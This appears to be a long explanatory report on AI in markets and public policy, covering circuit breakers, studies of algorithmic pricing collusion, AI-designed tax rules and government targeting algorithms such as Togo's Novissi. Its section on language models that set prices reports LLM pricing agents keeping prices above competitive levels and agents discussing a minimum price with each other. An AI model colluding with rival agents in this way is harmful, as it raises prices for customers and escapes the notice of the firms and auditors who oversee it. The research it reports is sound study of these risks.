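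Another problem with Breeden's idea of a market-wide switch for faulty AI is deciding whose orders to stop. European exchanges already require members to label orders from algorithms. The label identifies a firm's algorithm but not the outside model or data it uses. Regulators would need that information to stop only the firms affected by a faulty update.

### Pausing the whole market

A circuit breaker can work even if nobody knows who caused a fall in prices. The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 is the best-known evidence that circuit breakers can work. It gave buyers time to place orders, and futures prices stopped falling. But this is only one event, and prices might have recovered anyway.

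The same event shows that pausing one market can leave another under stress. Futures trading stopped for five seconds while shares kept trading, and many of the worst share trades came after futures had begun to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. Regulators have since lowered that threshold to 7% and added price bands for individual shares. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

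On 24 August 2015, the new bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many of these affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders couldn't easily value a fund while some of its shares weren't trading, and several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

A threshold can also attract the price. If an index is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to hurry. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. The two thresholds were so close that when trading resumed after the first pause, the market was already near the second.

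America's thresholds are further apart than China's. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7% threshold paused the market on four days. Trading resumed each time, and the market's fall never reached the next threshold of 13%. This went better than in China, but no one can know how those days would have gone without the pauses.

None of these market-wide thresholds would have stopped Knight, whose orders pushed some shares up and others down.

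### Cancelling the trades

The last defence is to undo the trades. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from the stock's 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold a $50 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold for $21 did not.

Cancelling trades can hurt the buyers who helped stop the fall. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at $15 during the crash and sells them at $45 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 100 shares without owning them. If the trader then has to buy them back at $50, the $3,000 profit becomes a $500 loss. A trader who expects this may not buy in the next crash.

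Regulators therefore narrowed the rules after 2010, so that traders would know more clearly which trades would stand. When Knight made its error in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear most of the loss.

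## Trading and pricing programs that learn to collude

Circuit breakers and kill switches deal with prices that move too fast. Programs can also do slower harm by keeping prices too high, which sets off no alarm. Firms that secretly agree to do this are colluding. Simulations show that learning programs can keep prices high without agreeing or exchanging messages, and a study of German petrol stations suggests that something similar may happen in real markets.

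### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar goods, and each sets either a high or a low price every week. Their weekly profits are:

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A earns $100, B earns $100 | A earns $20, B earns $130 |
| **A charges the low price** | A earns $130, B earns $20 | A earns $60, B earns $60 |

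If they competed for only one week, each would charge the low price, because it earns more whatever the other shop does. Both would then earn $60.

Shops that compete every week can do better. Suppose each charges the high price if both prices matched the week before, and the low price if they didn't. If A undercuts B once, this happens:

| Week | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
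|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | Low | High | $130 | $20 |
| 3 | Low | Low | $60 | $60 |
| 4 | High | High | $100 | $100 |

A gains $30 in week 2 and loses $40 in week 3, so undercutting costs it $10. Unless A values a dollar of next week's profit at less than 75 cents of this week's, the threat of a one-week price war is enough to keep prices high, which economists call tacit collusion.

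### How a program can learn this

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn, now and later, in each situation. After each period it updates one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.95, charging the high price every week is worth $2,000 to shop A. Undercutting once and then returning to the high price is worth 130 + 0.95 × 60 + 0.95² × 2,000, or $1,992.

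Suppose the entry for undercutting in A's table is $2,050 and the other entries are right. With α = 0.15, each attempt at undercutting moves that entry 15% of the remaining distance to $1,992. A has to undercut 13 times before the entry falls below $2,000 and the program switches to the high price. The program doesn't need any description of B or of price wars to do this. In practice B's program is also learning, so A's results keep changing, and the pair are not guaranteed to settle on high prices.

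### The 2020 pricing experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made two pricing programs compete. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. It therefore faced 225 possible situations and kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs chose at random at first, then experimented less and less. Training ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

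The researchers measured excess profit as:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. In the two-shop example, an average profit of $94 would give Δ = 34/40, or 85%.

The programs' average excess profit was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

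Programs may earn high profits because each would punish the other's price cuts, or because they learned badly and don't cut their prices. To find out which, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which can't respond to a rival's last price, charged close to the competitive price.

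### A threat or a habit?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that the programs were punishing each other. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs. If the strategy were meant to deter undercutting, there would be no obvious reason for a program to cut its price after its rival raised one.

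In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same price pattern from every possible situation, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not the response worked as a threat.

The researchers also calculated the best possible strategy against each trained program. It raised profits by 17.5% on average, so a well-planned departure from the high prices would usually have been profitable. The programs stopped experimenting before they found such a strategy. Calvano's team had reported that its programs lost only about 0.2% by not choosing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier test allowed one change at a time, while theirs allowed a completely new strategy. When they trained five pairs for longer, using the 2020 stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4%.

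Customers pay the same high prices under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If programs keep prices high because they have stopped experimenting, a change of rival could disrupt them even though there is no threat to remove.

### Long training and unfamiliar rivals

Training took an average of 850,000 periods in a typical setting of the 2020 experiment. If a shop changed its prices every five minutes, training would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices started to rise well before training ended, and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first.

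However, a program may meet rivals in the market that its simulator did not include. When Calvano's team paired trained programs with rivals they had not trained against, excess profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A trained program therefore colludes little when it enters a new market, but it may learn to collude again within months if it keeps adjusting.

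The result also depends on how the programs learn and how many prices they can choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted programs reached the competitive price when they also estimated what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged. In their own tests, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that offering 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, cut the price measure from 64% to 23%.

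Excess profit can remain high even when sellers differ. In the 2020 experiment, it was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, but it fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

Another objection is that few firms may use Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that it is widely used to set real prices. But simpler programs can also end up with high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which two programs sometimes tested similar prices at the same time. If both happen to try a high price at once, neither loses customers to the other, and both record a good result.

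### Traders that hold back

Financial markets remove part of the objection about time, because programs can trade thousands of times a second. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs in a simulated market. In each period:

1. Two or more programs learn an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell.
2. Noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons, place random orders.
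3. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price.
4. Other investors, who ignore news about the asset, buy more when it is cheap compared with its usual value.

Informed traders collude by trading less. Suppose an asset usually worth $100 is really worth $112, and every 1,000 shares bought raise its price by $1. Two competing traders would each buy 4,000 shares, pushing the price to $108, and earn $16,000 each. If each bought only 3,000, the price would stop at $106 and each would earn $18,000. But if one then bought 4,500 while the other still bought 3,000, the first would earn $20,250 and the other only $13,500.

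The programs learned to limit their trading in two ways. The first, which resembles a threat, appeared when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news. Under these conditions, prices revealed how much the informed programs had traded. The programs traded cautiously, but after an unusually large price move they traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced everyone's profit. Small moves did not trigger this response. The programs' excess profit fell to zero when the researchers hid the last price from them.

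When there was little random trading, the programs captured about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, which made their profits about 10% higher than under competition. Dou and colleagues found that no small change of strategy would have raised a program's profits. Their check could miss larger profitable changes, like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in the pricing experiment.

The second route, which needs no threat, appears when random orders dominate the price or when the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $10 on average, but luck adds or subtracts $100. A program that loses $90 on its first attempt may never try the trade again, so its low estimate remains. A program that gains $110 will repeat the trade until its estimate falls to about $10. The programs therefore correct their overestimates of aggressive trades but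 keep their underestimates, which gradually steers them all towards cautious trades. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively in a market like this, the other didn't respond. They call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Both routes make prices less informative. Dou's team measures informativeness by dividing the variance of the informed traders' orders by that of the noise traders' orders. If the informed traders cut every order by a quarter, as in the example, this ratio falls by 44%. The price also ends up $6 from the true value instead of $4, which harms anyone who relies on it to judge what the asset is worth.

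Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At a thousand periods a second, the shortest run would fit into one trading day, but the longest would take more than eight years of trading. The researchers say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. As in the pricing experiment, the programs might then meet different rivals in the real market from those they trained against.

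### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. These agents didn't need to communicate, whereas the agents running the simulated vending machines described earlier discussed a minimum price with each other.

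Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions greatly affected prices. The researchers traced part of this effect to the models setting prices to avoid price wars. A firm could therefore end up with collusive prices because of a phrase that doesn't mention cooperating with rivals, and an auditor who read the instructions might not notice anything wrong.

Language models can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves. These are simulations, with far fewer sellers and products than most real markets.

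### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

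In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about 2 cents.

Tacit collusion would produce this pattern. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the study used data on prices, not on the programs that set them, so it can't show whether the programs learned to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software supplier helps its customers coordinate. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any fuel brand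 or software firm.

### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law bans agreements and "concerted practices". These laws clearly cover firms that agree on a price and use software to enforce it, and Calvano and colleagues argue that such cases raise no new legal problem. Firms that only watch and respond to each other's prices generally break neither law.

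Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling such behaviour collusion, because Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement or intent. Dou's team defines collusion by what traders do and earn. The choice of word doesn't change the harm, but under current law, whether there was an agreement can decide a case.

Laws against market abuse have a similar gap. American prosecutors usually have to prove that a trader meant to manipulate the market, as Sarao did when he placed orders he planned to cancel. European rules can apply without proof of intent, but they focus on false signals and artificial prices, and a program that buys 3,000 shares when it could have bought 4,000 has placed a genuine order.

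Recent American cases and laws mainly concern rivals that share software. In August 2025 an appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels hadn't broken the Sherman Act merely by each licensing the same pricing software. That November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage would have to stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

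None of these measures clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn from public prices. Calvano's team suggests that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which isn't possible with a human manager. The results from 2026 suggest that the test should pair the program with unfamiliar rivals and check how it responds to price rises as well as cuts. Such a test could show that a program keeps prices high, but a court would still need a law that makes this illegal even when the firms have no agreement.

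## Designing taxes and public policy in simulation

Taxes and benefits change what people gain from their decisions. An income tax reduces how much a worker keeps from an extra hour of work, as does a benefit that shrinks as income rises. Since 2020, researchers have trained programs to choose tax and benefit rules by testing them on simulated people and, in a few experiments, on paid volunteers.

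### A planner and the people who respond

A power line has the same limit whatever dispatch an operator chooses. People respond to a new tax by working less, retiring early or moving income to another year. Designing a tax is therefore a two-level problem. A planner picks the rules, people adapt to them, and the planner's score depends on what happens once they have adapted:

choose τ to maximise W(τ, b), where each person i chooses bᵢ to maximise uᵢ(τ, b)

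Here τ is the set of tax rates and b is everyone's behaviour. The function uᵢ is person i's utility, which measures how well off that person is, and W is social welfare, the planner's objective.

Reinforcement learning can train the tax planner and the simulated workers at the same time, but training is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If the planner tries very high taxes early on, workers that have barely learned to earn may learn to do nothing.

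Researchers at the software company Salesforce and their colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, the AI Economist. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, stabilised the training by introducing the difficulties gradually:

1. The workers practise without taxes for 50 million steps. Effort costs them little at first and more later.
2. Taxes begin under a cap that gradually rises. The planner picks rates largely at random, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
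3. The planner's choices become less random, and it shifts towards rates that raise social welfare while the workers keep adapting. The two stages with taxes last a billion steps.

When the planner started optimising too soon, its score didn't improve, partly because the workers were still making poor decisions.

### An economy of gatherers and builders

The main version of the simulated world has four workers on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and a larger one has ten. The workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Each worker's utility is:

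u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the total effort spent, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η were 0.5, a worker's first 100 coins would add 20 to utility and the next 100 only about 8.

Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It can observe prices and what everyone owns, but not how skilled they are. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and shares it out equally.

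The less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed them to specialise. Higher taxes made incomes more equal and reduced total income, as economists would expect.

The planner's score combines these two effects:

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is everyone's coins added together. Equality is 1 minus the average gap between two people's coins, divided by twice the average holding. It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything. For four people, the score works like this:

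| Coins after tax | Productivity | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 700 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 150, 150, 150, 450 | 900 | 0.67 | 600 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |

The researchers also trained planners on a different objective, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with lower incomes.

### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate, meaning the tax on the next dollar earned, at each income z:

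best rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is how much the planner values an extra dollar for people earning more than z, compared with the average person. The number a is larger when few people earn more than z compared with the number earning about z. The elasticity e measures how strongly income responds to tax. If e is 1 and people keep 10% less of each extra dollar, they earn roughly 10% less. With G = 0.4, a = 1.5 and e = 0.4, the best tax rate is 50%. If e is 0.8 instead, the best rate falls to 33%.

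Zheng's team first tested the AI Economist in a simple economy where 100 workers each choose their hours once and don't trade. The Saez formula gives the optimal tax rates in this economy, and the trained planner found nearly the same ones.

In the world with four workers, the planner scored at least 12% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and 8% higher on weighted utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The planner's tax schedule was unusual because it set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates above and below that range.

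Trade explains much of the advantage. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income.

Trade also made the elasticity hard to measure. A standard statistical estimate gave 0.87, but the formula worked best in the simulation with a value of about 3. The researchers used the best-performing value in their comparison, so the formula lost despite an advantage that a real finance ministry wouldn't have.

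### Workers that game the tax

The simulated workers learned to reduce their tax bills by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100 coins. A worker who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70 coins.

This works only if a higher bracket has a lower rate than one below it. The workers did it under the AI Economist's schedule and the Saez schedule, but not under a version of the US federal tax, where rates rise with income. The AI Economist's schedule lost revenue this way but still collected the most overall.

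### Tests with human players

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same system, also reports tests with people. The researchers recruited American workers from an online platform, put them in groups of four and paid them a bonus that depended on their utility in the game. The groups played five-minute games under no tax, the US schedule, the Saez schedule and a fixed schedule from the AI Economist, in random order.

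This early version of the planner had beaten the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity with simulated workers, but the two were about level with people. In a first round of 51 games, the learned schedule clearly beat only the option of having no tax. In a second round of 60 games, it significantly outperformed all three alternatives on a measure that gives poorer players more weight.

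The schedule worked for people without retraining, but their game was simpler than the original. The researchers had to remove trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and removing it also removed the main reason the Saez formula falls short. People also behaved differently from the simulated workers. Some blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners.

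### A rule that players voted for

The AI Economist's designers chose its objective themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a program at DeepMind to find a rule that players would vote for.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decides how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

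Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each of the others has 2 and contributes both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which three standard rules would divide as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

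Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player who contributes one more coin gets back only 0.4, so contributions fall over time. Paying players in proportion to the number of coins they contribute preserves the initial inequality. Paying them according to the fraction of their coins they contribute gives the richer player only 2.5 coins for the 5 contributed, and a player who stops contributing leaves less for everyone.

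Koster's team used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people played. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the planner to win the votes of these simulated players. Each player's vote depended on how much they received compared with their starting coins. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people and used the data to improve the simulated players.

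The learned rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the tests, people played under two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to use again:

| Alternative | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66% of 776 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 61% of 740 |
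| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 55% of 1,744 |
| A rule trained on perfectly self-interested players | 57% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

The referees had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. The learned rule did worst when the starting coins were most unequal. It won only 47% of the vote against payment by fraction, too close to an even split to show which rule was preferred.

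The rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who form a majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less.

### Language models as simulated citizens

Self-interested programs and neural networks trained on one game reproduce only a small part of human behaviour. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried using language models as simulated citizens, because the models can play people with different jobs and opinions.

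In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, different biographies and skill levels based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. Each copy chose its working hours, and another copy acted as a planner that proposed tax rates. The planner did best when the workers had 128 steps to adapt before each tax change.

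With seven tax brackets, the planner raised social welfare by 93% compared with current US rates. A search that started from the planner's schedule and tried nearby rates reached 114%. The researchers summarise their results as an improvement on the Saez approach, but in their detailed figures the planner falls 10% to 35% short of it. The large gain over US rates also needs caution, because in this version each worker lost utility if the language model judged its character dissatisfied with the tax, and the researchers set that penalty so that one badly chosen bracket could halve a worker's utility. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a similar planner made incomes more equal without much loss of productivity.

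Other researchers have checked simulated citizens against real households. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict what families do after events such as a stimulus payment or a job loss. Most models predicted real behaviour better than the weak baseline of assuming no change. *Economic World Model* (2026) trains its simulated households on repeated interviews with real ones and uses them to study government borrowing.

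*S²-MAS* (2026) simulated how 1,060 Chinese urban households responded to the country's 2018 tax reform, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. Because the reform had already happened, the simulation could be compared with what people actually did. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that the data used to develop the system included these households, so the system may have had an unfair advantage.

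*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) notes that language models were less averse to losses than people and gave more weight to immediate rewards. A simulated citizen with these tendencies would save too little for retirement, and a planner might then recommend a pension subsidy that real people don't need. Adding more citizens doesn't help if they all run on one model, because they make the same mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, describes a simulation of New York City with 8.4 million agents, but recommends using language models alongside existing methods, not in place of them.

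### Learning to set interest rates

Central banks raise interest rates to slow inflation and cut them to support employment. A common benchmark is the Taylor rule:

interest rate = r + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y

Here r is the normal interest rate after inflation, π is inflation, and y is how far the economy's output is above its sustainable level, all in per cent. If r is 2%, inflation is 3% and output is 1% above that level, the rule gives an interest rate of 6%.

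In a Stanford student project, *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) compared nine learning methods with this rule. They fitted a simple model of the economy to American data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, the program could raise or lower the interest rate by half a point, or leave it alone. It received a penalty for missing its targets of 2% inflation and 4.5% unemployment, and a small one for changing the rate.

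Simple Q-learning did best, with an average total penalty of 615 over up to 20 simulated years, compared with 683 for the Taylor rule and 715 for never changing the rate. Its lead over the Taylor rule was about a sixth of the typical spread between runs. The researchers also tested every method in the same model they had used for training and concluded that the methods weren't ready to guide real decisions.

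*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a larger gain from an interest-rate rule that Hinterlang and Tänzer trained, again in a model fitted to past data.

### When an assumption is wrong

A planner can find the best rule for its simulator and still choose badly for the real economy. Suppose a government taxes all income at a single rate t, and total income is proportional to (1 − t)^e. Revenue is then proportional to:

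t × (1 − t)^e

Revenue is largest when t = 1/(1 + e). A planner that assumes e is 0.25 sets a rate of 80%. If e is really 1, the best rate is 50%. Revenue at 80% is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the best rate, so the government collects 36% less than it could. It also collects 70% less than the planner predicted. More training wouldn't help, because the planner has already found the best rate for the value of e it assumed.

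The opposite mistake costs less. A planner that assumes e is 1 when it is 0.25 sets the tax rate at 50% instead of 80% and loses 21% of the possible revenue.

Errors this large are realistic. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the best tax rate can range from about 20% to 80%, depending on the elasticity assumed. Some simulators also give results that are hard to believe. Rawat describes a planner with 1,000 simulated taxpayers whose tax schedule produced a nineteenfold improvement in output per person over the 2022 US tax rates. No change in income tax could plausibly do that in a real country, so the result probably reflects the simulator more than the tax.

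### People change when the rules change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new public policy, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, households might save most of a surprise tax rebate, but they would probably spend more of it if the government promised the same rebate every year, because they could count on the money. A government that looked only at the surprise rebate might wrongly conclude that rebates do little for spending.

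Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids the problem because the simulated workers adapt to each new tax. This is an advantage over a model like the one in the Stanford project, where the economy responds to interest rates in the same way whatever rule the central bank follows. But adaptation helps only if the simulated workers have the same goals and options as real people. The investment game illustrates this risk, because the rule trained on self-interested players led the richer player to stop contributing.

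To imitate real people, researchers need data on how they behave under the new rule, but they can't collect it until they have the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a way round this for small games. They start with a random rule, record how people play and vote, train a better rule on simulated copies of those people, and test it on a new group. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The method would be harder to use for a real tax system, which a government can't easily change seven times to gather data.

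*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that past data remain useful if a policy change is so modest that the public takes a long time to notice it. By this argument, a central bank could use past data to test a slightly different interest rate, but the data would not help a government test a completely new tax system.

### When a measure becomes a target

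Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Yearly income is a reasonable measure of a worker's ability to pay tax until the tax depends on it. When it did, the simulated workers shifted income between years, which changed their yearly income but not their ability to pay.

The AI planner trained against simulated workers who were already gaming its taxes, so its schedule took their tricks into account. A formula worked out on paper doesn't have the benefit of this training. But the training covered only the tricks that the simulator allowed, and the workers couldn't hide income, move abroad or set up a company, as real taxpayers can.

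The planner's score can also fail to serve its purpose, because equality times productivity counts coins but not effort. If a tax schedule makes everyone work twice as hard for 5% more coins and equality stays the same, the score rises by 5% even though most workers may be worse off.

### Who chooses the objective

Even a perfect simulator couldn't determine how much equality is worth. The AI Economist gives the same score to an economy where three people have 100 coins each and one has 700 as to one where all four have 100. Many people would prefer the first because nobody in it is poorer, while others would prefer the second because large gaps in wealth can give the rich too much power.

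The choice of objective affects which tax schedule comes out best. In Zheng's experiments, the Saez schedule always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The researchers reply that their planner can optimise any objective, so a government could choose its own. The government would still have to make this political choice, but the choice would be explicit.

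Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let the players decide by voting. They acknowledge that a majority can then use the rule against a minority, and suggest that the objective should protect minorities, much as laws do. Karten's team saw this problem in a simulation where three workers elected the planner. Two of them kept voting for each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Voting also doesn't settle who should take part. DeepMind's players were British and American users of online work platforms, and they judged the rules only by playing a short game.

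### Whether governments use these rules

There is no public evidence that any government has adopted a tax, benefit or interest-rate rule found this way, though a finance ministry could have tested such a planner privately. In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and the newer work on simulated citizens still consists of experiments. Zheng's team says its results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Koster's team regards its method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to accept or reject.

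Governments use rules from the older, mathematical branch of the same field. Economists have designed auctions for broadcasting licences and systems that match pupils with schools or donated organs with patients. Designers can often prove in advance that such rules have useful properties, for example that bidders gain nothing by lying about what a licence is worth to them, whereas a trained planner usually comes without such proof.

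Rules designed by AI can also be hard to defend in public. Tacchetti's team points out that the original AI Economist set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues say they can't explain their tax schedules intuitively. Koster's team avoided this problem by giving its planner no memory of earlier rounds, so the rule was simple enough to draw on a two-dimensional chart. The software governments already use on the public mostly applies rules that people wrote, or scores individual cases.

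## Algorithms in real government decisions

Governments use software on the public in three main ways: to choose whom to help or inspect, to issue decisions such as demands for repayment, and, more recently, to read, draft or weed out rules with language models. Togo's emergency cash programme and Switzerland's placement of refugees are among the best-measured examples of choosing whom to help. The best-known failures are Australia's Robodebt, which issued debts automatically, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a model picked families for investigation. All of these except Robodebt used machine learning.

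### Finding Togo's poorest people by phone

In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, which paid people about $20 a month through their mobile phones while COVID-19 restrictions kept many from working. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census dated from 2011. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter register. It then wanted to reach the rural poor, but had enough money for only about 29% of people in the districts it had chosen.

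Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this:

1. A model estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. The government used a list of the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative districts.
2. Interviewers phoned 8,915 people in the eligible areas and asked about their possessions and living conditions.
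3. A second model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty in the survey, then scored other phone users.
4. The programme paid the registered people whom the model scored as poorest.

The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of people:

| Method | Share of the poorest 29% reached |
|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 47% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% |
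| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% |
| Random choice | 30% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 22% |

The trained model outperformed the other methods available to Togo at the time, but it still missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. That figure depends on an estimate of who was poor, because the phone survey didn't measure household consumption. The researchers inferred consumption with a formula that explains about half of the variation.

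In a simulated national programme, the phone model reached 50% of the poorest, while two standard household questionnaires reached 60% and 63%. Togo had no questionnaire answers for its whole population and couldn't collect them during a pandemic. The phone model also goes out of date. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10–14%, which cancelled most of its advantage over choosing recipients by district.

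People without phones couldn't receive the money. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but they could check this only for households with phone records.

Many people dropped out before the model scored anyone. Suppose 100 poor adults live in the eligible cantons. About 87 are registered voters, which the programme required. About 40% of those try to sign up, and 72% of those who try succeed, after an average of four attempts. That leaves 25 people, of whom the model selects 12. These figures are rough because the real steps overlap, but even a perfect model would have reached only about 25 of the 100. More radio advertising or help with registration might have done as much good as a better algorithm.

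### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

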